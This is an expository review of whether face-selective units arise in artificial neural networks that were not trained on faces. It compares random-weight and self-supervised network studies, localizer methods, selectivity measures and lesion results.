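# Face-selective units in neural networks that were not built or trained for faces

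## What a face-selective unit is and how it is found

A face-selective unit is an element of an artificial neural network, roughly the counterpart of a single nerve cell, that responds more strongly to pictures of faces than to pictures of anything else. Engineers can produce such units deliberately by training a network to recognise people, but the units also appear in networks that nobody built or trained for faces. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained a network on a large collection of unlabelled everyday photographs and found units in it that responded more to faces than to bodies, scenes, written words or objects.

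Any system that learns to interpret visual input may develop face-selective units because of how faces look or how often they appear. The result may also depend heavily on the test used to find these units, and those that pass it may have less in common with each other, and with face-selective neurons in the brain, than their shared name suggests.

### Face cells and the fusiform face area

The question comes from neuroscience, where Charles Gross discovered neurons in the macaque brain that respond to faces. In *Cortical face processing systems*, Yovel, Duchaine and Freiwald (2024) count this among the greatest surprises in their field, since few people had expected single cells to respond to something so complex and meaningful. Brain imaging later showed that many of these cells sit together in patches several millimetres across. Typically, 90% or more of the cells in a patch that respond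 to pictures are face-selective, though the exact figure depends on the criterion for selectivity.

In people, the best-known counterpart is the fusiform face area, or FFA. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a proxy for neural activity. In 12 of 15 subjects, they found an area of the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, that was significantly more active when the person looked at faces than at objects. They then tested the area with houses, hands and scrambled faces. Researchers who study networks have since borrowed this method of finding candidates with one set of pictures and testing them with another.

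Neighbouring regions respond most to places, bodies and written words. Most kinds of object have no such region, which is partly why faces seem special.

### Three explanations

On one view, primates are born with some mechanism for faces. Newborn monkeys and humans prefer to look at face-like patterns, and *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* (2024) reported a face-selective response near the site of the adult FFA even in the youngest infants scanned. *Fusiform face area development correlates with development in higher-order social brain regions* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Thye and Richardson, 2026) describes two current versions of the idea that something other than ordinary vision drives the FFA. In one, a crude face template below the cortex steers the infant's gaze towards face-like shapes, though the paper notes that there is no direct evidence for such a template.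 In the other, infants seek out faces because social contact is rewarding, and the visual cortex specialises as a result.

Another view is that face selectivity comes mainly from experience. Babies constantly see faces up close, and adults have a lifetime of practice in telling them apart. If practice matters most, the same tissue should be able to become selective for other things, and there are reports of selectivity for cars and birds in the FFA after enough experience with them. Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, argue that the inborn structure is a general-purpose hierarchy of orderly maps of the visual field, on which experience builds face regions. Their main evidence is that monkeys raised without seeing faces lacked face regions. They also acknowledge findings that seem to conflict with this view, including face-related responses in people blind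 from birth.

Research on these networks has drawn attention to the idea that face selectivity is a by-product of general visual learning. Prince and colleagues reason that a system that has to tell every picture apart from every other picture needs a varied set of visual features, and that some of those features will belong mostly to faces. This explanation overlaps with the one based on experience, because what a network learns depends on the pictures it gets. But it doesn't require an unusual amount of practice with faces, or that faces be especially important. On this view, faces are one kind of content among many, and the same need to tell pictures apart also produces units for scenes and for words.

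These views are hard to separate in living subjects because, as Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, nobody can fully control how much visual experience of one category an individual has had. With a network, researchers choose every picture and know every connection, and the network gets no social reward for attending to people. If face-selective units appear in it anyway, face selectivity in general does not require an inborn face mechanism. Brains might still have such a mechanism, though, or arrive at the same selectivity by another route.

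### How a vision network works

A digital picture is a grid of numbers. A convolutional network, the type in most of this research, passes the grid through a series of layers. Each layer has a set of filters, and a filter is a small block of numbers, its weights. The computer lays the filter over one patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. Most networks then replace a negative result with zero, so that the response is

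$$r = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b)$$

where the $x$ values come from the patch, the $w$ values are the weights and $b$ is a constant. Repeating this across the whole picture gives a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer takes the stack of maps as its input, so later filters can respond to combinations of simpler patterns, spread over larger parts of the picture.

A unit is usually one filter's output at one position. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a widely used network from 2012, has 256 filters, each with a 13-by-13 grid of positions, for a total of 43,264 units. Baek and colleagues count the same filter at two positions as two units, as do Prince and colleagues. Other researchers count whole filters. A single filter can therefore contribute up to 169 units to one paper's total and only one to another's, which matters when comparing percentages.

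Four designs recur in this literature. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. VGG16 follows the same plan with sixteen layers and smaller filters. ResNets have shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to its output, which makes it possible to train much deeper networks; a common version has 50 layers. Vision transformers cut the picture into square patches instead of passing it through a stack of sliding filters. They turn each patch into a list of numbers and update each list using the others, so a unit is one number in one patch's list.

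An untrained network has random weights. Baek and colleagues, for example, drew them from a bell curve centred on zero, with a width that keeps signals at a similar strength from layer to layer. Training then changes the weights in many small steps that reduce some measure of error.

When training uses labels, the error is the mismatch between the network's output and the category people assigned to the picture. The standard collection is ImageNet, with about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. None of the categories is "face", though many of the photographs contain faces. Here, an object-trained network is one that has learned to name categories like these.

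Training without category labels (self-supervised training) needs some other source of error. Prince and colleagues mainly used a method called Barlow Twins. It makes two distorted copies of every picture in a batch, for instance by cropping and recolouring, and the network turns each copy into a long list of numbers. Training adjusts the weights so that each number comes out the same for both copies of a picture, while different numbers in the list vary independently of one another. The network can't meet both requirements by giving every picture the same list, so it has to find many separate ways in which pictures differ.

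To find out what a trained or untrained network could be used for, researchers add a readout, a simple classifier that they train on the network's responses while leaving the network itself unchanged. Baek and colleagues trained one to separate faces from other pictures. If the readout succeeds, the responses contain the information in a form that a simple rule can use. But the readout has learned from labelled faces even when the network has not, so "the network detects faces" slightly overstates the result.

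### The localizer

The FFA sits in a somewhat different place in each person, and fMRI researchers find it with a localizer, a standard set of pictures from several categories. The same pictures work on a network. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, and Prince and colleagues used the same set and nearly the same procedure:

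1. Present the localizer pictures and record the response of every unit in a layer to every picture. The set has 288 greyscale pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, and 144 scrambled pictures.
2. For each unit, compare the responses to faces with the responses to each other category separately. The usual tool is a t test, which divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty of that difference.
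3. Keep the units that pass all five comparisons. Dipani and Ratan Murty required t to exceed 7 in each. Prince and colleagues instead set the cut-off in each comparison so that false positives should make up no more than about 5% of the units passing it.
4. Present held-out images, which played no part in choosing the units, and check that the preference for faces is still there.

Testing the selected units on new pictures guards against two problems. When the best units are picked from tens of thousands, part of each one's lead comes by chance from the particular pictures in the set. The localizer can also mislead systematically, because its "objects" are all cars and guitars, and a unit could separate faces from those simply by responding to round things. (Arcaro and Livingstone note that face-selective neurons in adult monkeys still respond to round objects.) Prince and colleagues therefore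 repeated the measurement with 400 colour pictures that included a much wider variety of objects. Dipani and Ratan Murty used 320 new pictures of faces, bodies, scenes and objects.

The choice of comparison pictures also affects where face responses are found in the brain. *Properties of face localizer activations* (2019) found a face response in the FFA on both sides of the brain when faces were compared with houses or landscapes, but only on the right when they were compared with mixed objects.

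The t threshold of 7, which Dipani and Ratan Murty call stringent, guards well against chance results but requires only a fairly weak preference for faces. With 288 pictures in each category and a similar spread of responses in both, t equals 12 times the difference between the average responses, measured in standard deviations. A unit therefore passes if its average response to faces is about 0.58 standard deviations higher than its average response to the other category. If the responses follow bell curves, a randomly chosen face draws a larger response from a unit at this threshold than a randomly chosen picture from the other category only about two times in three.

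### The selectivity index

To say how selective a unit is, as opposed to how sure one can be that it has some preference, researchers who record from neurons commonly use an index:

$$\text{selectivity index} = \frac{R_{\text{face}} - R_{\text{non-face}}}{R_{\text{face}} + R_{\text{non-face}}}$$

Each $R$ is an average response. A unit that responds with 6 to faces and 3 to everything else scores (6 − 3) / (6 + 3) = 0.33. Equal responses give 0, and a unit that responds only to faces gets 1. The formula does not work properly when a response is negative, so researchers who use it generally set the index to 1 when faces raise the response above its baseline and other pictures lower it below.

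A traditional cut-off for calling a neuron face-selective is a score of one third, which means a response twice as strong to faces as to objects. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing areas* (2020) applied this cut-off to network units, using 50 faces and 50 objects. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* (2026) used a lower one, accepting neurons whose response to faces was 130% of their response to houses, a score of 0.13. Neurons in the monkey's face patches usually score well above both cut-offs. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* (2020) reported averages of 0.63 and 0.64 in one such patch in two animals, which means the response to faces was between four and five times as strong.

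The index and the t test can disagree in both directions, as the four invented units below show. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the responses within a category, and t is calculated for 288 pictures per category.

| Unit | Response to faces | Response to each other category | Spread | t | Index | t above 7? | At least twice as strong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 1 | 72 | 1.00 | yes | yes |
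| B | 6 | 3 | 1 | 36 | 0.33 | yes | yes |
| C | 6 | 5 | 1 | 12 | 0.09 | yes | no |
| D | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0.33 | no | yes |

Unit A responds only to faces, while Unit C responds to everything but slightly more to faces. Both pass the t test, so a paper that relied on that test alone would count both as face-selective. Dipani and Ratan Murty point out that infinitely many response patterns satisfy the definition, in brains and networks alike. They warn that people tend to assume a unit labeled face-selective works like the brain's face regions, so they also compared responses picture by picture. Unit D fails the test even though its average response doubles for faces, because its responses vary too much from picture to picture.

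The choice of rule may matter less in practice than the table suggests. Prince and colleagues also tried a rule that required a unit to respond at least twice as strongly to faces as to every other category. This rule was stricter than their t test in some layers and more lenient in others, but the units selected by the two rules had very similar average responses to new pictures.

The same index value can mean quite different degrees of selectivity in different papers, because two formulas are still in use. Baek and colleagues also report a "face-selectivity index", but theirs divides the difference by the spread of the responses instead of their sum. Units B and D, which tie at 0.33 on the usual index, would score 3 and 0.5 on that one.

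### Grades of "no face-specific prior"

All this work depends on the claim that the network had no face-specific prior, meaning that nothing put into it in advance favours faces. Researchers mean several different things by this claim.

In the mildest version, nobody trained the network specifically to detect faces or recognise people, though "face" or "person" may have been one label among many. For comparison, Prince and colleagues used a network that was clearly trained for faces, having learned to identify more than 9,000 individuals from 3.3 million photographs.

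A stricter criterion excludes networks trained with face labels. Networks trained to name the ImageNet categories meet it, but their labels can still indirectly favour face detection. For example, ImageNet has categories for bow ties and sunglasses, and a face is a good clue to both. Training without labels removes this influence, so Prince and colleagues rest their main conclusion on self-supervised networks, although they also found face-selective units in a network trained to recognise objects.

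ImageNet contains many faces, so finding face-selective units in a network trained on it doesn't show whether the units needed experience of faces to develop. To test that, researchers have to remove the faces and train a face-deprived network. Baek and colleagues did so by looking through ImageNet and keeping 500 categories without recognisable faces. This also halved the number of categories, so a network trained on the reduced set differs from an ordinary one in more than its lack of exposure to faces. Because they sorted the images by eye, they may well have missed a few small or partial faces.

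The strictest case is a network with no training at all, where any selectivity must come from the design and the random weights. Sliding the same filter across a picture builds in some tolerance for where an object appears, but that helps with chairs as much as with faces. Baek and colleagues reported face-selective units even in untrained networks. Prince and colleagues, and later Dipani and Ratan Murty, also found some candidate units, but these units did not reliably prefer faces on held-out images.

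## Recordings from networks with random weights

The best-known argument that face selectivity needs no experience comes from a 2021 experiment by Baek and colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST). Three later studies reached the opposite conclusion.

### The 2021 experiment

Baek and colleagues removed AlexNet's three fully connected layers, which do the classifying, and recorded from the fifth and last convolutional layer. They repeated the count of face-selective units in 100 networks with different random weights, so that the result would not depend on a single set of weights.

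Their greyscale pictures showed faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs or scrambled faces, each on a background of scrambled noise. Each of the six classes had 260 pictures. The group matched the classes for brightness, contrast, size and position, so that a unit could not separate faces from chairs just because the faces were brighter or larger. They used 200 pictures from each class to pick units and kept the other 60 for later tests.

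A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to any non-face class. The group used a rank-sum test, which ranks the responses to two classes by size and checks whether one class tends to rank higher. The cut-off was P < 0.001, with no correction for the number of units tested. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units passed, with a standard deviation of 63 across networks.

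That is 0.58% of the layer, compared with 0.008% in the first layer, 0.047% in the second, 0.49% in the third and 0.53% in the fourth. Baek and colleagues concluded that selectivity needs a hierarchy of several successive rounds of filtering. But units in later layers also draw on a larger area of the picture, which should help them separate any two classes of object.

The group then used a selectivity index to compare 465 of these units with 158 face-selective neurons from monkeys. The typical values did not differ significantly (P = 0.077), but the full distributions did differ in a second test. Most of the detailed tests use the same 465 units, well above the average of 250 per network, so the figures from those tests may not describe a typical network.

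### Controls and preferred pictures

To test whether the units respond to whole faces or just to parts, such as an eye or a patch of skin, Baek and colleagues cut faces into small patches and shuffled them. They also made "texforms", pictures that keep a face's texture statistics but lose its overall shape. Intact faces drew clearly stronger responses than either control, and the controls drew no stronger responses than ordinary non-face pictures. It is unclear from the description whether the group counted the scrambled faces as a non-face class when selecting the units. If so, the stronger response to intact faces than to scrambled ones is partly a result of that selection. The texform result does not have this problem, and it shows that the units depend on how light and dark are arranged over a fairly large area.

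The group used two further methods to produce a picture of what each unit responds to most strongly. In reverse correlation, they showed the network 2,500 images of bright and dark blobs at random positions, weighted each image by the unit's response to it and added up the weighted images. They then added the result to a fresh set of blobs and repeated the process 100 times. The other method, X-Dream, uses an image generator and a search procedure that keeps the images with the strongest responses and recombines them. With both methods, the pictures for face-selective units looked somewhat like faces and correlated better with real faces than the pictures for other units did.

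Much of the pictures' resemblance to faces could come from the way the group chose the units. Suppose a unit multiplies a picture by a set of weights and adds up the products. It will respond more to faces than to chairs only if its weights resemble the average face more than they resemble the average chair. Searching thousands of random patterns of weights for those that respond more to faces will therefore turn up patterns that look slightly like a face, and reverse correlation then recovers those patterns. Baek and colleagues also measured the resemblance against the same 200 faces that they had used to pick the units. The resemblance was modest. In the weakest comparison for reverse correlation, the picture from a face-selective unit matched faces better than the picture from another unit in only about 58% of pairings. X-Dream's generator had learned from ImageNet photographs, so it could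 contribute natural-looking shapes itself.

The units also responded less to upside-down faces, as face cells in monkeys do. But every face used to select the units was upright, so a unit that responded to any regular feature of the upright layout, such as dark patches above a lighter one, would show the same drop.

Baek and colleagues called some units viewpoint-invariant because a test found no significant difference in their responses to faces seen from five angles. The test used only ten different faces at each angle, so it could easily miss a real difference.

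The group also varied the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of the standard value, and neither the number of units nor their selectivity changed much. This is limited evidence of robustness, because multiplying all the weights in a network of this type by a constant mostly scales the responses in proportion, which changes neither the result of a rank test nor the selectivity index.

### More than chance, but more of what?

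With 43,264 units and a cut-off of P < 0.001, chance alone could produce a fair number of apparently selective units. If no unit had any real preference, the expected number passing a single comparison would be

$$43{,}264 \times 0.001 \approx 43$$

The expected number of false positives is below the upper limit of 43. Half of those 43 units would respond less to faces, which leaves about 22, and the requirement that a unit pass against every non-face class lowers the number further. Units that share a filter or overlap in their input are not independent, but this affects how widely the count varies, not its expected value. The observed average of 250 is almost six times the upper limit, so Baek and colleagues had found something other than statistical noise.

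What the calculation rules out is that faces and the other classes have the same effect on the units. They could differ in effect for many reasons that have nothing to do with detecting faces. For the simple unit described above, the difference between its average responses to faces and to chairs is

$$\Delta = w \cdot (\mu_{\text{face}} - \mu_{\text{chair}})$$

where $w$ is the unit's set of weights, each $\mu$ is the average picture of a class, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Unless the two average pictures are identical, almost any random $w$ gives a difference. About half of all random units will lean towards faces and half towards chairs.

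Real units also replace negative values with zero, which creates another way for classes to differ. If a filter's raw output follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, its average after negative values are set to zero is about 0.4σ. A class of pictures that makes the raw output vary more will therefore produce a higher average response, even if its average picture is the same as every other class's. This can happen even when overall contrast is equal, because one class may have more of its contrast in fine lines and another in broad patches, or in different parts of the frame. Baek and colleagues cite earlier work showing that random filters followed by pooling, which merges neighbouring responses, can be selective for fine or coarse detail.

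These differences can be small and still pass the significance test. With 200 pictures per class, a unit reaches P < 0.001 if a randomly chosen face draws a larger response than a randomly chosen chair in about 60% of pairings, where 50% would mean no preference.

The counts for the other classes fit this explanation. Alongside the 465 face-selective units, the group listed 772 units selective for horns, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands. An innate horn detector is an implausible explanation for the horn count. A unit with random weights will still respond more to some class than to the others, and the class that most units prefer seems to depend on how its pictures differ from the rest. In a further analysis, Baek and colleagues found that units in untrained networks preferred 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and suggested that faces may not be special.

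Other work confirms that random networks organise pictures in systematic ways. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) searched for dimensions of variation between pictures that recur across networks. Untrained networks shared such dimensions far more than chance would predict. The more widely a dimension recurred among them, the better it accounted for people's judgments of which picture is the odd one out. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared networks with fMRI responses in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex. Untrained networks matched V1 as well as trained ones did when the pictures were the size used in training, and better when the pictures were larger, an advantage the paper attributes to the mismatch in size. Random weights therefore preserve much of what distinguishes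 one kind of picture from another, and in a network with tens of thousands of units, some will respond differently to almost any two groups of pictures an experimenter chooses.

### Detecting faces from the responses

Baek and colleagues also tested whether the untrained network's responses were good enough to detect faces. They trained a readout on responses to 40 pictures of faces and 40 of other things, then tested it on further pictures. None of these pictures had been used to select the units. The readout performed better with even a single face-selective unit than with shuffled responses, and about as well with the 465 face-selective units as with all 43,264 units. It did much worse with 465 units that had no preference for any class.

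The face-detection test is the best evidence in the paper that the preferences are real, because both the faces and the non-faces were new. However, they came from the same matched collection, so any consistent difference between its classes was also present in the test pictures. Units selective for horns, flowers, chairs and hands also supported face detection about as well as the face-selective units did, so detection did not depend on the face-selective units. Baek and colleagues explain that with so few classes, a readout can learn that a picture is a face from how units for other classes respond to it.

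### Three tests with other pictures

Prince and colleagues ran their localizer on an untrained AlexNet as a check on their main result. In the first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 units, 14.6% were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 35.7% in the trained network. The selective units had an average t value of 6.6, compared with 13.4 in the trained network. These figures pool the four categories, so they do not show how many units were selective for faces. When they repeated the comparison with a second set of pictures, in colour, the trained network's units scored highly again, but the untrained network's units did not.

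Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, did the same with an untrained ResNet-50. They picked candidate units by comparing 150 faces with 150 objects and 150 scenes, again at P < 0.001 for each comparison. Then they measured the candidates' average response to two standard sets of localizer pictures, the colour set that Prince and colleagues had used and the greyscale set from which Baek and colleagues had adapted their own pictures. The untrained network's units did not meet the criterion for selectivity, which required the group to respond more to faces than to every other category in the new sets, including several not used in the selection.

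The pictures Janini and Cichy used for selection suggest how this can happen. They placed the faces on plain grey backgrounds, often with a wide border, while the scenes filled the frame. A random filter could separate the faces from the scenes by the amount of blank grey, which doesn't work when all the pictures have the same kind of background. Candidates in the early layers of trained networks failed the same test, so the problem is not limited to random weights and seems to affect any unit that responds to simple properties of a picture.

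Dipani and Ratan Murty tested the most networks: AlexNet, two sizes of ResNet and a vision transformer, each with five different sets of random weights. They report that none of the 20 networks met their criterion for selectivity across faces, bodies and scenes at a strict threshold of t > 7. However, in their methods section they write only that "several" of the networks had no units above the threshold, so the others may have had a few. With a looser threshold of t > 3, they found candidate units, but these did not consistently keep their preference on held-out pictures. They conclude that training is essential and note that this contradicts earlier claims.

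### Why the results differ

| Study | Cut-off for each comparison | Non-face pictures used to pick units | Non-face pictures in the later test | Did the preference hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baek and colleagues | P < 0.001 (t of about 3.3) | hands, horns, flowers, chairs | no new set listed | yes |
| Prince and colleagues | adjusted to limit false positives to about 5% | bodies, scenes, objects, characters, scrambled pictures | new bodies, scenes, words, varied objects | no |
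| Janini and Cichy | P < 0.001 (t of about 3.3) | objects, scenes | two other sets, with up to eight kinds of non-face picture | no |
| Dipani and Ratan Murty | t > 7, or t > 3 | bodies, scenes, objects, characters, scrambled pictures | new bodies, scenes, objects | not consistently at t > 3 |

Different thresholds explain part of the disagreement. Baek and colleagues' cut-off corresponds to a t value of about 3.3, so their units could easily fail to reach t > 7 even if no one made a mistake. At comparable thresholds, all four studies found candidates. Janini and Cichy used the same significance level as Baek and colleagues, so a stricter cut-off cannot explain why their candidates failed.

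The choice of network and the definition of a face-selective unit don't explain much either. Three of the four studies included AlexNet, and Baek and colleagues counted units in the same way as Prince and colleagues. The choice of layer could matter more, since Prince and colleagues drew their main comparison from a fully connected layer that Baek and colleagues had removed. But Janini and Cichy found no robust selectivity in the output of any of the four stages of an untrained convolutional network.

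The non-face pictures probably matter most. Baek and colleagues tested their units on new faces, but their methods list no new non-face pictures for this test. The new faces were 50 unused ones from their own collection, 16 from earlier monkey experiments, 50 photographs from a large face database and 50 computer-generated faces. Each set drew significantly stronger responses than non-face pictures, and even in the weakest result a new face drew the stronger response in about 73% of pairings with a non-face. But Baek and colleagues had picked the units partly for responding weakly to a particular collection of hands, horns, flowers and chairs, and they apparently compared the new faces only with more pictures from that collection. Some of the new faces were also in colour, while the original non-face pictures were grey, so the careful matching no longer applied.

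The three later studies changed both the faces and the non-faces together. Prince and colleagues picked units with the greyscale localizer and tested them on colour pictures, while Janini and Cichy picked units with a different collection and tested them on the greyscale one. The preference failed in both cases, so a peculiarity of one set of pictures is unlikely to explain the failure.

No later study repeated the 2021 selection exactly, with the same six classes, and then tested the resulting units on both new faces and new non-faces. A few of those units might pass that test. The KAIST group does not appear to have published a reply. On current evidence, random networks contain units that reliably prefer the faces in one collection to the other pictures in it, but there is little reason to think those units would pick out faces in general.

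### An odd result about training

Baek and colleagues found that training AlexNet on ordinary photographs reduced its face selectivity, the opposite of what one would expect if experience produced that selectivity. They trained the network to name objects using three versions of ImageNet: the reduced one without recognisable faces, the ordinary one, and one with an extra category of face pictures. Selectivity was lower than in untrained networks after training on either of the first two versions, even though many photographs in ordinary ImageNet contain faces. By the paper's own measure of effect size, the fall was slightly larger with ordinary ImageNet. Selectivity rose only when the training images included the face category.

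The number of face-selective units fell from 4,267 in the untrained networks to 2,452 after training without faces, 3,561 after ordinary training and 3,585 after training with the added faces. Baek and colleagues suggest that training with faces prunes the weakly tuned units and sharpens the strong ones. Face detection improved after training with the added faces and got worse after training without faces, which fits that idea.

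The added pictures were the study's own face images, though, and the network had to learn them as a labelled category. The rise therefore reflects learning to recognise those faces and isn't evidence that ordinary visual experience sharpens face selectivity. The fall after training on ordinary ImageNet is harder to reconcile with the later studies. Prince and colleagues found more than twice as many selective units after training, with much higher t values. Their main network learned without labels, but they also found such units in one trained to name objects.

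The measure that Baek and colleagues used may explain some of the conflict. Their index divides by the spread of the responses, so a unit that responds strongly to some faces and not at all to others can get a low score, and training may produce many such units. They also measured the index on a single collection of pictures. Training could reduce a unit's preference for faces on that collection while making the preference much more likely to hold on others. These explanations are guesses, because none of the later studies applied the same index to the same pictures.

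Baek and colleagues propose that random wiring gives a newborn animal a rough preference for faces, which experience then refines, though they say this early tuning need not resemble an adult's. For experience to refine this preference, the units that initially prefer faces would have to be the ones that later become face-selective. The experiment does not show this, because the group compared the units that passed the selectivity test before training with those that passed it afterwards, and did not track individual units.

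### "Beauty-selective" units

Shu, Xu and colleagues (2024) later applied the same approach to a finer distinction, the attractiveness of faces, in *The Spontaneous Emergence of “A Sense of Beauty” in Untrained Deep Neural Networks*. They used an image generator to make faces and adjusted them along a scale of attractiveness learned from labelled examples. All the faces were of Asian women, seen from the front or from either side. They counted a unit in the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet as beauty-selective if its response changed significantly with the level of beauty (P < 0.01) but not with the direction the face was pointing. In the condition with the most such units, 2.4% qualified, compared with 1.39% in a trained network.

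At P < 0.01, about 1% of the 43,264 units, or some 430, would pass the beauty test by chance. The untrained network had about 1,040, well above chance, while the trained network was not far above it. Both counts are inflated because they come from the condition that yielded the most passing units.

Unlike the face-selective units reported in 2021, the beauty-selective units were most common in the first layer and became rarer towards the last. A first-layer filter in AlexNet covers 11 by 11 pixels of an image 227 pixels wide, which is far too small to capture the proportions of a face. Moving a generated face along the beauty scale presumably changes its skin texture, shading and colour as well as its shape, and small random filters could pick up any of these changes. Most of the units preferred one end of the scale or the other, as would also be expected if the filters were responding to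 a gradual change in the image.

Shu and colleagues trained a readout to pick the more beautiful of two faces, and it succeeded when the faces came from different levels of the scale. When both came from the same level, and people's choices between them determined the correct answer, the beauty-selective units did no better than non-selective ones. The units apparently tracked how the image had been adjusted rather than what people found attractive.

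However, the study also tested a readout, trained on the generated faces, on real photographs. It had to compare 200 women from a standard face database, whose attractiveness 100 volunteers had rated. The readout did better with beauty-selective units than with non-selective units or raw pixels. Petrova (2026), in *Researchers find AI spontaneously develops a sense of facial beauty without training*, took this as proof that the ability generalises. Both the more attractive and the less attractive faces were new, which makes this a better test than replacing only one of the two groups. But smooth skin or uniform lighting could affect both the ratings and the responses of random filters, and Shu and colleagues did not match the photographs for such properties.

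## Recordings from networks trained on everyday photographs

Ten years before the dispute over random weights, engineers at Google and Stanford found a face-selective unit in a trained network. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether a face detector could develop from unlabelled pictures. If it could, they reasoned, a baby might in principle learn to group faces together just by seeing many of them, without guidance or reward.

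One network with a billion adjustable weights was trained for three days on 1,000 computers, using one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Its nine layers repeat three steps three times: filtering, pooling neighbouring responses, and evening out local contrast. The network learned by turning its input into filter responses and rebuilding the input from them. A penalty kept most pooled responses close to zero, so units tended to respond strongly only when a picture contained the patterns they matched.

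Le and colleagues then tested every unit as a face detector on 37,000 new pictures, of which 13,026 were faces from a standard collection and the rest were ImageNet photographs. For each unit they tried 20 cut-off values and kept the best result. The best unit was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the best unit in the same network with random weights and 64.8% for always answering "no face". They also tested a much simpler detector, which measured how closely each picture resembled a single patch cut from a training frame. The best of 100,000 such patches was right 74% of the time, so a simple template achieved more than half of the unit's gain over always answering "no face".

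The 81.7% figure is somewhat inflated because the group chose the best unit and measured its accuracy on the same pictures. The faces and the other pictures also came from different collections, which may have made them easier to tell apart. But both advantages applied equally to the network with random weights, which reached 67.0%, so the gap is good evidence that training mattered. The best unit still responded when the group shifted, resized or turned a small set of faces. Other units detected cat faces and human bodies, with accuracies of about 75% and 77%.

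### Learning by matching altered copies

Later work mostly uses networks that learn by matching altered copies of a picture instead of rebuilding it. *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method that Prince and colleagues chose for their main network. The method crops and recolours two copies of a picture, and may also mirror them, turn them grey, blur them or invert their brighter tones. The original version converts each copy into a list of 8,192 numbers.

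Training compares these lists across a batch of pictures. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation between number $i$ for one copy and number $j$ for the other. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\text{loss} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

The first part is zero when each number is perfectly correlated between the two copies, and the second part is zero when different numbers are uncorrelated. The constant λ sets the balance between the two parts, and Zbontar and colleagues got the best results with λ = 0.005.

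The second part has a small weight, but it covers about 67 million pairs of different numbers. If all 8,192 numbers tracked the same property perfectly, the first part would be zero and the second about 335,000, so duplication adds a large penalty.

Zbontar and colleagues tested each part by leaving it out. With both parts, a readout's top prediction was the correct ImageNet category 71.4% of the time. Accuracy fell to 57.3% without the second part and to 0.1% without the first, the latter being the rate expected from random guessing among 1,000 categories.

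The formula doesn't include any categories, but it can still separate faces from other content. A number that tracked the overall colour of a picture would often differ between the copies, because the method changes colours at random. A number that tracked whether the picture contained a face would match much more often, because mirroring, recolouring or moderate blurring doesn't remove the face. It would also add information that numbers tracking grass or straight edges don't provide. Prince and colleagues add that pictures that look alike tend to come from the same category, so a network that organises pictures by appearance also roughly sorts them by category.

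Cropping complicates this account because one copy may show a person's face while the other shows only a shoulder and part of a car seat. Training still pushes the network to produce matching lists for both, which should make it more likely to associate faces with whatever usually surrounds them.

The formula also applies only to the final list of numbers. A network could satisfy it while spreading information about faces across all the units in its earlier layers, with no single unit preferring faces. Researchers therefore have to record from individual units to find out whether they come to prefer faces.

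### Faces, bodies, scenes and words in one network

Prince and colleagues trained an AlexNet on ImageNet with this method, ignoring the labels, and ran the localizer on each layer. They found small groups of units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words. The average t value was highest for face-selective units (9.3), followed by units selective for scenes (8.9), words (8.1) and bodies (7.4). Selective units were generally more common in later layers and had stronger preferences there. A single layer could contain all four kinds, so the network did not need a separate pathway for each.

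An average t of 9.3 still indicates a fairly mild preference. By the calculation used for the threshold of 7, a random face draws a stronger response than a random picture from another category about seven times in ten. In the first fully connected layer, where the average t was 13.4, a random picture from the preferred category would draw the stronger response nearly four times in five. As a group, though, these units kept their preference on the second set of pictures, which was in colour.

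Prince and colleagues also tried a method that, unlike Barlow Twins, directly compares one picture with another. It makes five altered copies of a picture, pulls their codes towards a common average and pushes them away from the codes of recently seen pictures. This network also had units for all four categories, though fewer for bodies, so the result did not depend on Barlow Twins.

An AlexNet trained with the ImageNet labels also developed all four kinds of unit. Prince and colleagues point out that telling apart 1,000 categories, many of them very similar, also requires fine distinctions between pictures. On that view, the two kinds of training have much in common, so it is unsurprising that they produce similar units.

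Body-selective units were rare in the main network, whereas the human brain has large areas selective for bodies. Prince and colleagues suggest that ImageNet may show too few poses and social interactions. If they are right, the kinds of units a network develops depend heavily on its training images.

### What happens when the units are removed

A unit may respond more strongly to faces than to other images without contributing to the network's performance. To test what these units contributed, Prince and colleagues zeroed the output of every face-selective unit in the seven layers they targeted. They repeated this lesion separately for units selective for bodies, scenes and words.

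Since this network had never learned category names, the group first trained a readout on its last layer to classify images into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the readout's five highest-ranked categories, a measure called top-5 accuracy. Before any lesion, top-5 accuracy averaged 61.5%. The group did not retrain the network or the readout after the lesions, so neither could learn to compensate.

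Removing the face-selective units lowered top-5 accuracy on the ten most affected categories by an average of 53.2 percentage points. The group identified those categories using half of the test pictures and measured the loss on the other half, so the figure is not just a result of picking the worst scores. Removing the scene-selective units instead raised accuracy on the same ten categories by 2.4 points.

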